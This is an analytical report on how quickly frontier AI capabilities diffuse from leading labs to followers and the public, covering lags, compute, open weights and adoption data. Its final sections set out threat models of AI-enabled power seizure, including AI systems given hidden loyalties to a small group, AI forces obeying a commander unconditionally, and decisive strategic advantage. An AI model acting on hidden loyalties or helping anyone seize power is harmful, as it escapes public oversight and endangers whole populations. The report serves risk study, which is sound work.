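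Sometimes it is enough for a follower to know that something can be done. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately. Within seven months, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the detailed architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold was close but clearly worse, scoring about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it also used about half the compute.

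Followers can also invent things themselves, which is the only one of these routes that could take them past the leader. DeepSeek, for instance, devised GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that other developers have noticed. But Epoch AI points out that the biggest advances, including the first reasoning models and the Transformer design behind modern language models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

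### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts R1's release lag at 130 days, the exact time between those two dates.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that training o1 took about ten times as many. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. The true ratio could be quite different, though Epoch AI is more confident that some developers who followed o1 used several times less compute.

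R1 had not caught up on every measure. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, found it 12.1 points behind on their own set of reasoning tests. An updated version of R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. The lag can therefore be put at four months or at more than eight, depending on how close a follower must come to count as having caught up.

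Both figures count from o1-preview's public release, but OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier. Other leading labs may have reproduced the method much faster than DeepSeek. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, OpenAI's lead over its nearest competitor was far shorter than public releases suggest.

R1 is also an unusually favourable case for followers. Reasoning improved efficiency much more than most innovations do, so a developer with few chips gained a lot by adopting it quickly. DeepSeek may also have trained partly on outputs from other companies' models, which would make R1 an imperfect test of what a follower can do independently.

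### The compute gap

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. More efficient methods can narrow such a gap only if they help the poorer company more than the richer one. If both adopt a method that helps them equally, the richer company still has ten times as much effective compute.

Epoch AI doubts that invention favours companies with less compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more can test more ideas. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. However, researchers who are short of compute have more reason to look for savings, and trying a risky idea uses fewer resources when the training run is small.

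Copying also has limits. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If they could simply copy what works, they wouldn't need most of those experiments. Leaders copy too, especially from followers that publish their methods.

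Epoch AI tentatively concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference, even with the several-fold saving from distillation. It adds that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could change this.

At first sight, a lag of about six months seems too short for a tenfold gap. A simple model shows how the two can fit together. Let effective compute be the amount of compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *G* every year and the follower always has 1/*R* as much. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

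log *R* / log *G* years.

If *G* is 10 (an invented figure), a tenfold gap means a lag of 12 months. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, *R* falls to 2.5 and the lag to just under five months. A follower can therefore have a short lag and still be at a large and lasting disadvantage in compute.

The lag in this model stays constant as long as *R* does. Epoch AI similarly suggests that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much in the past few years because the overall compute gap probably hasn't either. But American companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls restrict China's supply of chips. If the tenfold gap grew to thirtyfold, the lag in the example would rise from five months to more than ten, even with the same help from distillation.

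### Cheaper training helps both sides

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs don't necessarily erode a lead. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance (the "access effect"), but every developer can also get more from its existing budget (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders can therefore go on discovering new capabilities first while older ones spread.

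Suppose that reaching a certain level of capability costs $100 million, and that training then becomes four times as efficient. A company with $25 million can now reach that level, but a company with $1 billion still has 40 times the budget and can train a model that would previously have cost $4 billion.

Which effect matters more depends on the danger. The access effect increases the danger that many people could use AI to find flaws in common software, because the level of ability required is fixed and gets cheaper to reach every year. The danger that one company could overpower everyone else depends more on its margin over the others, which greater efficiency doesn't reduce unless followers gain more from it than the leader does or extra ability stops being useful.

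### Kimi K3 as a test

Kimi K3 partly fits this picture. The 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reported for K3 would narrow a tenfold gap only to fourfold, even if American companies had made no progress in the meantime. K3 came close to the leaders but didn't overtake them on most broad measures, as one would expect from the work of Epoch AI and of Pilz, Heim and Brown.

It is harder to explain how K3 overtook the models of several richer companies. In July 2026, Nathan Lambert ranked developers by their best public model and put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The ranking partly reflects timing, since Google's entry was a model from its lighter Flash line. Still, a large budget doesn't guarantee a leading model.

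Lambert had expected the gap to widen as training became more expensive. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, he said that it seemed to be narrowing instead, and that he was coming to think Chinese developers get more out of their capital. He added that nobody outside the companies could be sure why. One Moonshot engineer's explanation was that catching up costs less than pushing the frontier. A follower can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for. If this is the main reason, K3 is weak evidence about whether Moonshot could lead, because that advantage disappears once there is no leader to follow.

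Total spending may also exaggerate the gap in compute for research and training, because Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses half of them to serve customers, while a follower has 10 units and uses one. The leader has ten times as much compute in total but only about five and a half times as much for research and training. This gap widens when the follower's model becomes popular, because serving customers then takes more of its compute. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3 came out because it couldn't keep up with demand.

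Moonshot may also have had more chips than outsiders assumed. Lambert thinks Chinese developers greatly increased their access to restricted chips in the months before K3, partly by using chips in other countries such as Malaysia. His co-host, Florian Brand, mentioned that the Chinese company behind the LongCat models says it trained one of them entirely on Chinese chips. Without knowing how much compute Moonshot used, outsiders cannot tell how much of K3's success came from efficiency and how much from extra hardware.

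### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with a breakthrough, other developers work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next breakthrough. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. Their main finding is that this time has halved with each era.

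| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between leaders' releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agents | Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days |

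This is good evidence that followers are reaching earlier levels sooner. The halving is less certain, because there are only three eras and SemiAnalysis chose the tests and the models. The third era began with two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The trend looks much neater with Opus 4.5, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

Leaders also sped up. In the first two eras, followers took a little more than two of the leaders' average release intervals to catch up. In the third, they took about three by one comparison and three and a half by the other. Followers caught up in fewer months, but leaders released at least as many new models in that time as before. Smaller, more frequent releases could explain some of the increase in intervals, so the increase doesn't prove that followers are falling behind.

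Because of this cycle, an analyst who measures the lag late in an era, when followers have absorbed the last breakthrough, will get a reassuringly short figure that may not apply after the next one. The risk of concentration is greatest just after a breakthrough, when past lags are least useful for predicting how long the new lead will last.

### Opening weights is a choice

A follower that catches up may keep its model closed. The leader would still have a competitor, but nobody else could download the model and run it independently. Several developers have changed their minds about whether to release their models for download, some more than once.

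In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward", citing privacy, safety and the benefits of outside developers' work. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next generation of models closed, at least at first. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

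On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a large model called Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that everyone should have access to advanced models, but the licence limits commercial use. Meta also kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening the company's most advanced technology.

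**Alibaba.** From mid-2024 Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept the best ones closed, selling access through its cloud business. In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no open language models for more than five years. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the issue. That August it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but its flagship models have stayed closed. EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* describes the release as a move to compete with Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

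Moonshot has been more consistent, promising weights within two weeks of announcing both K3 and K3.1 Pro. Lambert thinks Chinese companies first opened their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. He believes most of them care more about building the best model than about openness, so they might close their models once they no longer need the publicity.

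**Amazon.** On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. Amazon (2026) says customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. In *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026), an Amazon executive says the market lacked a capable open model from a trusted American company. Fried adds that Amazon also has a commercial reason, since it can give the model away and still earn money by running it for customers.

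Amazon's motive looks fairly durable because it doesn't depend on selling the model. Meta's record is less reassuring, since it changed direction at least twice in little more than two years. Most of these decisions fit a pattern in which companies open their weights when they are trying to win users from someone else, so a follower that took the lead would have less reason to open its weights.

### How many developers keep the open frontier close

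In July 2026, Lambert and Brand counted seven or eight Chinese developers that publish model weights, and Fried names five American ones. But having many such developers provides little security against concentration if only one or two of them are near the frontier.

One way to check is to remove the best open developer and measure the lag again. By Raschka's count for 3 December, removing Moonshot's models could have increased the open lag from 93 days to as much as 177, the lag for Ergo. Ergo had been out for only two days, and the best American open model before it was weaker.

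Amazon's tests give a rough idea of how quickly quality falls after the top two. DeepSWE is a public programming test, and AI SWE is a held-out one that Amazon built from tasks in its own businesses.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | AI SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| Ergo | Amazon | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 69.5% | 44.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 67.3% | 51.3% |
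| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 59.1% | 39.4% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 56.6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic | 71.3% | 85.3% |

Two open models beat Opus 5.5 on the public test and two more came within four points of it, but none came within 19 points of it on the held-out test. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, and a model may do well on tasks from the company that built it even if those tasks were not in its training data. Neither explains why the other open models did so much worse than Opus 5.5.

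The held-out result leaves open whether K3.1 Pro has really cut the lag to two months. K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, released in late April, and far lower than GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. These scores are compatible with a lag of anywhere from two months to a little over six.

Developers' decisions are not fully independent either. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. Lambert takes this as a sign that the Chinese government doesn't consider current models very dangerous, and expects the government to act if that view changes. It could then stop Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek from publishing their next models with a single decision.

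Users would keep the weights they already had, but the open frontier would stop advancing until someone else passed K3.1 Pro. Amazon would be the most likely to do so, and it has released one open frontier model so far.

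## Finding out who can use what has spread

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run them. Researchers therefore need to separate elite diffusion, the spread of a capability to a few other well-resourced companies or states, from broad diffusion, its spread to ordinary firms, institutions and citizens. The lags measured so far mostly describe elite diffusion, because they end when another developer has a comparable model.

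Finding out how far a capability has spread means asking who can train a comparable model, who can run one, and who can use one effectively. Only companies with very large amounts of compute can train frontier models. Running a finished model takes far less compute, and customers can rent one by the token. Effective use depends on skills, data and permission to change how people work. A hospital might rent a leading open model on the day its weights are released and still need three years to start using it on the wards.

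### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI trained it to work with weights of only four bits each. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200, a common AI accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an operator needs ten of them just to hold the model at 1,400 gigabytes. The published files take up about 1,560 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to eleven or twelve.

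The model uses 104 billion of its parameters, about 4%, for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts and so all the parameters must stay in memory. The chips also need room for each user's text, which can run to a million tokens. Northflank, a cloud hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving customers and has published no minimum.

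At a hypothetical rent of $3 an hour per accelerator, ten would cost about $263,000 a year and 64 about $1.7 million. A large university could afford the smaller sum, but most local newspapers and small law firms could not. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips fit in a single server and have enough combined memory to hold the whole model.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. According to a copy of its text on Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 to 12 months and the card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A 40-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 20 gigabytes, so it fits on one card, whereas Kimi K3 would need 44.

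It is uncertain whether this still holds, since Epoch AI's list of publications has no update through the end of October 2026. In September, Mozilla used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to compare models by the hardware they need. The best open model of any size scored three points below the leading closed model. The best that ran on one server scored ten points below it, and the best that ran on one GPU scored 23 points below.

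Index points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, so Mozilla's comparison can't confirm or refute the original finding. But the single-GPU gap is nearly eight times the best open model's, which makes a six-month lag look too short for late 2026. Epoch AI had warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Two of its four measures were also sets of exam-style questions, which are a poor test of the long autonomous tasks that leading models now do.

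"About a year, and perhaps more" is therefore a reasonable estimate for general questions. Nobody has published a comparable home-hardware estimate for the capabilities that would help someone take or resist power.

### Renting an open model from a host

Most users of large open models never download them. Instead, a hosting company downloads the model, runs it on its own accelerators and charges customers by the token. Customers need only an account, as they do with a closed model. But several hosts can offer the same weights, so the developer can't withdraw the model from everyone.

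This route is already large. Cloutier and colleagues put the traffic of one host, Fireworks, at over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models, Mozilla counted open weights in eight of the ten busiest models in August, seven of them built by Chinese companies.

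These figures measure computing volume, so one company running agents all night can outweigh thousands of people asking questions. OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare prices, and its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. The figures are good evidence that hosted open models are a practical alternative, but weak evidence of how many people use them.

Price is a large part of the appeal. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. Mozilla's figures imply a slower fall of roughly threefold a year, with the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class dropping about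 60-fold over 45 months.

Both trends describe a fixed level of ability. Much of the progress at the top has come from models that cost more to run, so the newest capabilities can stay expensive even as last year's become cheap. Prices can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, though customers could look for another host with the same weights.

| Route | What the user needs | Distance from the top, September 2026 | Who can end access |
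|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | An account with its developer | None | The developer |
| Hosted open model | An account with any host | 3 points | Each host, but users can switch |
| Open model on one server | A server with several accelerators | 10 points | Nobody remotely |
| Open model on one GPU | One graphics processor | 23 points | Nobody remotely |

Hosting spreads access much faster than it spreads control. A host can read its customers' requests unless it takes special steps to prevent this, and it must obey the courts and governments of the countries where it operates. It also needs chips, and a few companies own most of them.

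Developers who have tried open models complain more often about running them than about their performance. In a survey of 1,411 developers reported by Mozilla, 27% named high infrastructure costs as a challenge and 23% named deployment complexity, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

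### How many firms use AI

The US government's main source on AI adoption is a fortnightly business survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. At the end of that period, the share was about 40% in the information sector, 14% in retail, and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Use grew only among firms with at least 20 employees.

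Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about use in any business function, so some of the apparent growth from earlier years comes from the new wording.

The survey gives every firm equal weight, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The share of employees who used AI may be lower, because a firm's whole workforce counts toward the 32% even if only one department uses it.

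Asking individuals gives an even higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a national survey said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some employees use a chatbot without their employer knowing, or the person who answers the Census questions doesn't think to mention it.

| Measure for the United States | Share | Period |
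|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in the past two weeks | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| People aged 15 to 64 using a generative AI product | 33% | April to June 2026 |

### How use differs between countries

The last row comes from Microsoft, which estimates adoption in most of the world's economies. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymised data from devices that run its software, then adjusts for its share of each market, internet access and population. Anyone who used a generative AI product at any time in the period counts as a user, whether they asked one question or worked with it all day.

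Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that its measure covers only selected websites and apps, so it misses AI features inside other software. Coverage is also poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and it uses a regional average for some countries.

Microsoft put AI use at 18.8% of the world's working-age population in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft stresses the widening gap between the Global North, its term for the richer industrial countries, and the Global South.

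| Period | North | South | Gap | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap widened in percentage points, but the ratio barely changed. The share of people using AI grew by about a quarter in both groups, and the North gained more points because it started higher. So the South is failing to catch up rather than falling ever further behind.

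Much of the difference comes from internet access, which about 90% of people in the North have, compared with 66% in the South. Among those with access, AI use in the first quarter was therefore about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3. A cheaper or more open model doesn't help someone without a connection unless it is small enough to run on a phone.

Better models can still remove some barriers. Microsoft attributes a rise of about five points in South Korea during late 2025 partly to GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than its predecessors.

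Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much people use one company's product, Claude. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means a country's use is proportional to its working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. A country with 1% higher income per person tended to have 0.7% higher use per person. If that relationship held across the whole range of incomes, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person.

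Use may even be getting more concentrated. According to BestHub's *What Anthropic’s New Economic Index Reveals About Claude’s Growing User Base*, the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in early 2026, up from 45%, but within the United States the share of the top five states fell from 30% to 24%. The index covers only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, and it doesn't count someone in Nigeria who uses a free Chinese model.

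Anthropic's latest edition contains little about geography. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, but roughly 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, so their experience is a poor guide to how ordinary people fare with AI.

### From access to effective use

None of these counts measures how well people use AI. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) tries to do so by tracking the use of "thinking capabilities", meaning AI use for complex work with several steps. The typical power user uses these capabilities about seven times as much as the typical user. Among more than 70 countries, some use them three times as much per person as others. OpenAI wants governments to increase the use of a product it sells, and heavy use isn't always productive. But a gap that large among people who all have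 accounts can't come from a lack of access.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic found people who have used Claude longer get better results. Practice seems to help, but people who get poor results may also give up, which would make long-standing users look more skilled than newcomers even if nobody improved. If practice explains much of the difference, early adopters keep an advantage after everyone else gains access.

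Elite diffusion is therefore much faster than broad diffusion. On the working estimate, another developer matches the leader's general ability in about six months. Once that developer publishes the weights and hosts install them, anyone with an account can rent the model almost immediately. Use spreads far more slowly. Microsoft's figure for the share of the world's working-age population using generative AI rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 and by one point in the second. At those rates, it would reach half in five to eight years. Adoption could speed up, but the measure is already very lenient because it counts any use of any model.

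### Ding on national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries become powerful through slow, wide adoption of technology, rather than by inventing the most important technology or dominating the newest industry. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raise productivity only when many different industries use them, which takes decades. The countries that do this best train large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. Higher productivity, sustained for long enough, then supports military and political strength.

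Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading economic power as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the late twentieth century Japan took a large share of the markets for consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

If Ding is right, a country's share of frontier models is a poor measure of its power. American companies build most of the leading models, yet the United States ranks only 21st in Microsoft's table of AI use by country, well behind Singapore and France. A country with slightly weaker models but much better adoption could gain more from AI over twenty years than the country with the best models.

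Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and AI could break the pattern by doing some of the engineering that adoption requires. A more important limit here is that the theory explains how nations gain economic strength over decades. A company that used a hacking capability against its own government would not need its country's factories to adopt AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

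The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advancing AI methods, building useful products and adoption by people and organisations, each of which has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings, reorganised production and retrained workers.

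Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline adoption figures. By 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect regulation and the need for testing to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where errors can kill.

The Census data fit this view fairly well, particularly the lack of significant growth among firms with fewer than 20 employees, but software does not fit it. Microsoft reports that AI agents accounted for 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on its GitHub platform in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise. Programmers already work on computers, can test the results quickly and rarely need a regulator's approval, and the same is true of AI developers.

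Slow adoption is therefore only partly reassuring for anyone worried about concentration. It delays any plan that depends on customers or ministries adopting the leading company's product, but it also delays adoption by the institutions that are supposed to act as a counterweight. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hold back a court or a hospital more than they hold back the leading company, whose own staff can start using a new model as soon as training finishes.

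### A balance abroad and a balance at home

Suppose a government uses the best available AI to watch judges, journalists and opposition politicians. Three months later a rival state has an equally good model, so diffusion has succeeded if it is measured by counting developers at the frontier. The rival can now defend its networks and answer threats, which leaves the first government with less power over other countries. But the judges, journalists and politicians are no better off, because the rival's model belongs to an army or a company that has no reason to help them.

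Competition between companies in the same country helps more, since an opposition party can buy from a second supplier. But one government has authority over all of those companies. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 under American export controls in June 2026 shows how quickly a state can make a closed model unavailable.

Supporters of open weights reply that citizens can download a rival's model and use it for themselves. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* provides some evidence for this. It found that DeepSeek's free, openly licensed model had spread most in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was also gaining users in Africa. The estimates for Russia and Iran are uncertain because data there are thin. Still, American services are mostly unavailable in those countries, so a Chinese model gave many people an AI system they could not otherwise have had.

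People who use DeepSeek's free app still depend on the company, which runs the service under Chinese law. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude to reword politically sensitive replies. People who run the weights themselves can retrain them and keep their questions private, but most users of the app will never do so.

Krikorian gives better examples in Mozilla's report. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Each of these groups can keep using its model whatever happens at the frontier. But they needed modest or specialised abilities,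 and a court trying to detect tampering by a much stronger AI would need a model closer to the best available.

Downloadable models can also give small groups serious offensive power. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An opposition group or a criminal gang could afford that, but a government could afford many thousands of such attacks. A ministry with 1,000 times as much computing power as its opponents could run 1,000 times as many agents using the same weights.

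The reply is therefore strongest for models some way behind the frontier. A newspaper that rents a hosted open model gets close to the leaders' general ability, but a hostile government can order domestic hosts to close the newspaper's account and try to block foreign ones. A model on the newspaper's own graphics card is 23 points behind, by Mozilla's figures, but it is much harder to take away because the police would have to find the machine.

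## Comparing the lead with the time needed to seize power

Slow adoption by courts, newspapers and opposition parties matters most if someone can do irreversible harm before they catch up. The conversion time is how long a leader would need to turn a lead in capability into power that others cannot undo. A short lead is dangerous if

conversion time < exclusive window.

The exclusive window (time unreleased plus release lag) was probably seven to eight months for the general abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Nobody has measured how long it takes to seize power with AI, because nobody has done it yet.

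*The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or several would end up in control, starts from a similar comparison between how fast the first power-seeking system gains power and how long it takes a second one to appear. The draft treats this as a first thought that needs refining, and the inequality above also needs refining.

### Which steps must fit inside the window

Suppose a company spends two years winning government contracts, needs one month to overpower its opponents and then takes a year to consolidate its rule. If only the month of overpowering opponents requires an ability that nobody else has, a six-week lead is long enough for a plan that takes more than three years. The conversion time in the test should therefore include only the steps that depend on exclusive capability.

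A leader that stays four months ahead also gets a new window to act with every advance. Diffusion is most effective against plans that depend on surprise, because defenders can study an ability once they have it. It is less effective against plans that need only a margin of superiority, because the leader keeps that margin as long as it stays ahead.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that a short lead could be enough to seize power. The leader might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom thought that a project that built one months before anyone else might have time to stop every rival.

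His argument depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Rival projects are usually months or years apart. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time and restrain one another. A transition lasting months could lead to either outcome.

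Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a gradual transition could produce a winner. He drew on historical cases in which states with a large technological lead overpowered others. A 30-year lead at the old pace of progress would shrink to three years if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, and to about four months at a hundred times. He also assumed that the leader could hoard its innovations, so the argument fails if leaks speed up as much as research does.

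He later decided that one of the post's main arguments had an important flaw and published a corrected version, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The historical comparison is also far from present conditions. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years of ordinary progress, the leader would have to advance at 60 times the usual speed. The best estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 is about twice the usual speed.

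### What seizing one country would take

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how a few people could take over a single state, perhaps from inside its government. The argument does not depend on superintelligence or world domination, and it starts from the number of people a coup normally requires.

In August 1991 the Soviet Union's defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB joined other senior officials in trying to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. They formally commanded the army, the police and the security service, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were holding out. An army of AI systems that obeyed its commander unconditionally would have stormed it if ordered.

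Davidson and his co-authors identify three conditions that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons research. Only the third condition requires exclusive capability, so some steps of a seizure depend on the lead much more than others.

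| Step | Does it need an ability others lack? | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining a position in the army or administration | No, an election victory or a supply contract can provide one | Elections, procurement, trust |
| Making the AI systems there obey a small group | Only if the group must hide this from capable inspectors | Access to the systems and their training |
| Replacing people who might refuse orders | No, once widely available models can do their work | Installation, testing, machines |
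| Overcoming opponents at the decisive moment | Usually, if the opponents have good AI of their own | Preparation and the opponents' response |
| Keeping power afterwards | Only while others could still reverse the result | Obedience, money, foreign reaction |

A head of state whose forces already depend on obedient AI could attempt a coup with models that every rival also has. Fast diffusion between companies would hardly affect this danger. A company with no position in government needs its lead far more, because the army, the police and other companies could all try to stop it.

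Hidden loyalties fall between these cases. A developer could insert them during its lead and use them years later, when rivals have models good enough to find them. But a rival's model can find a hidden loyalty only if someone allows it to inspect the system. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent bodies access to the strongest AI. The most important defenders would then not have to wait for a competitor to copy it.

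### A constant lag with a growing gap

Even if followers stay the same number of months behind, the leader's advantage can grow. The capability gap is whatever progress the leader made during the lag:

capability gap = lag × leader's average rate of progress during the lag.

If the leader is advancing at five times the ordinary rate, a four-month lag amounts to 20 months of ordinary progress.

Suppose a leader speeds up fivefold on 1 January, and a follower that is four months behind speeds up by the same factor on 1 May. Between those dates, the capability gap grows from four months of progress at the original pace to 20 months, and it stays there afterwards. The follower still reaches every level exactly four months after the leader, so a chart of the lag would be flat.

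| Lag | Gap at the ordinary rate | Gap at twice the rate | Gap at five times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months' progress | 6 | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 60 |

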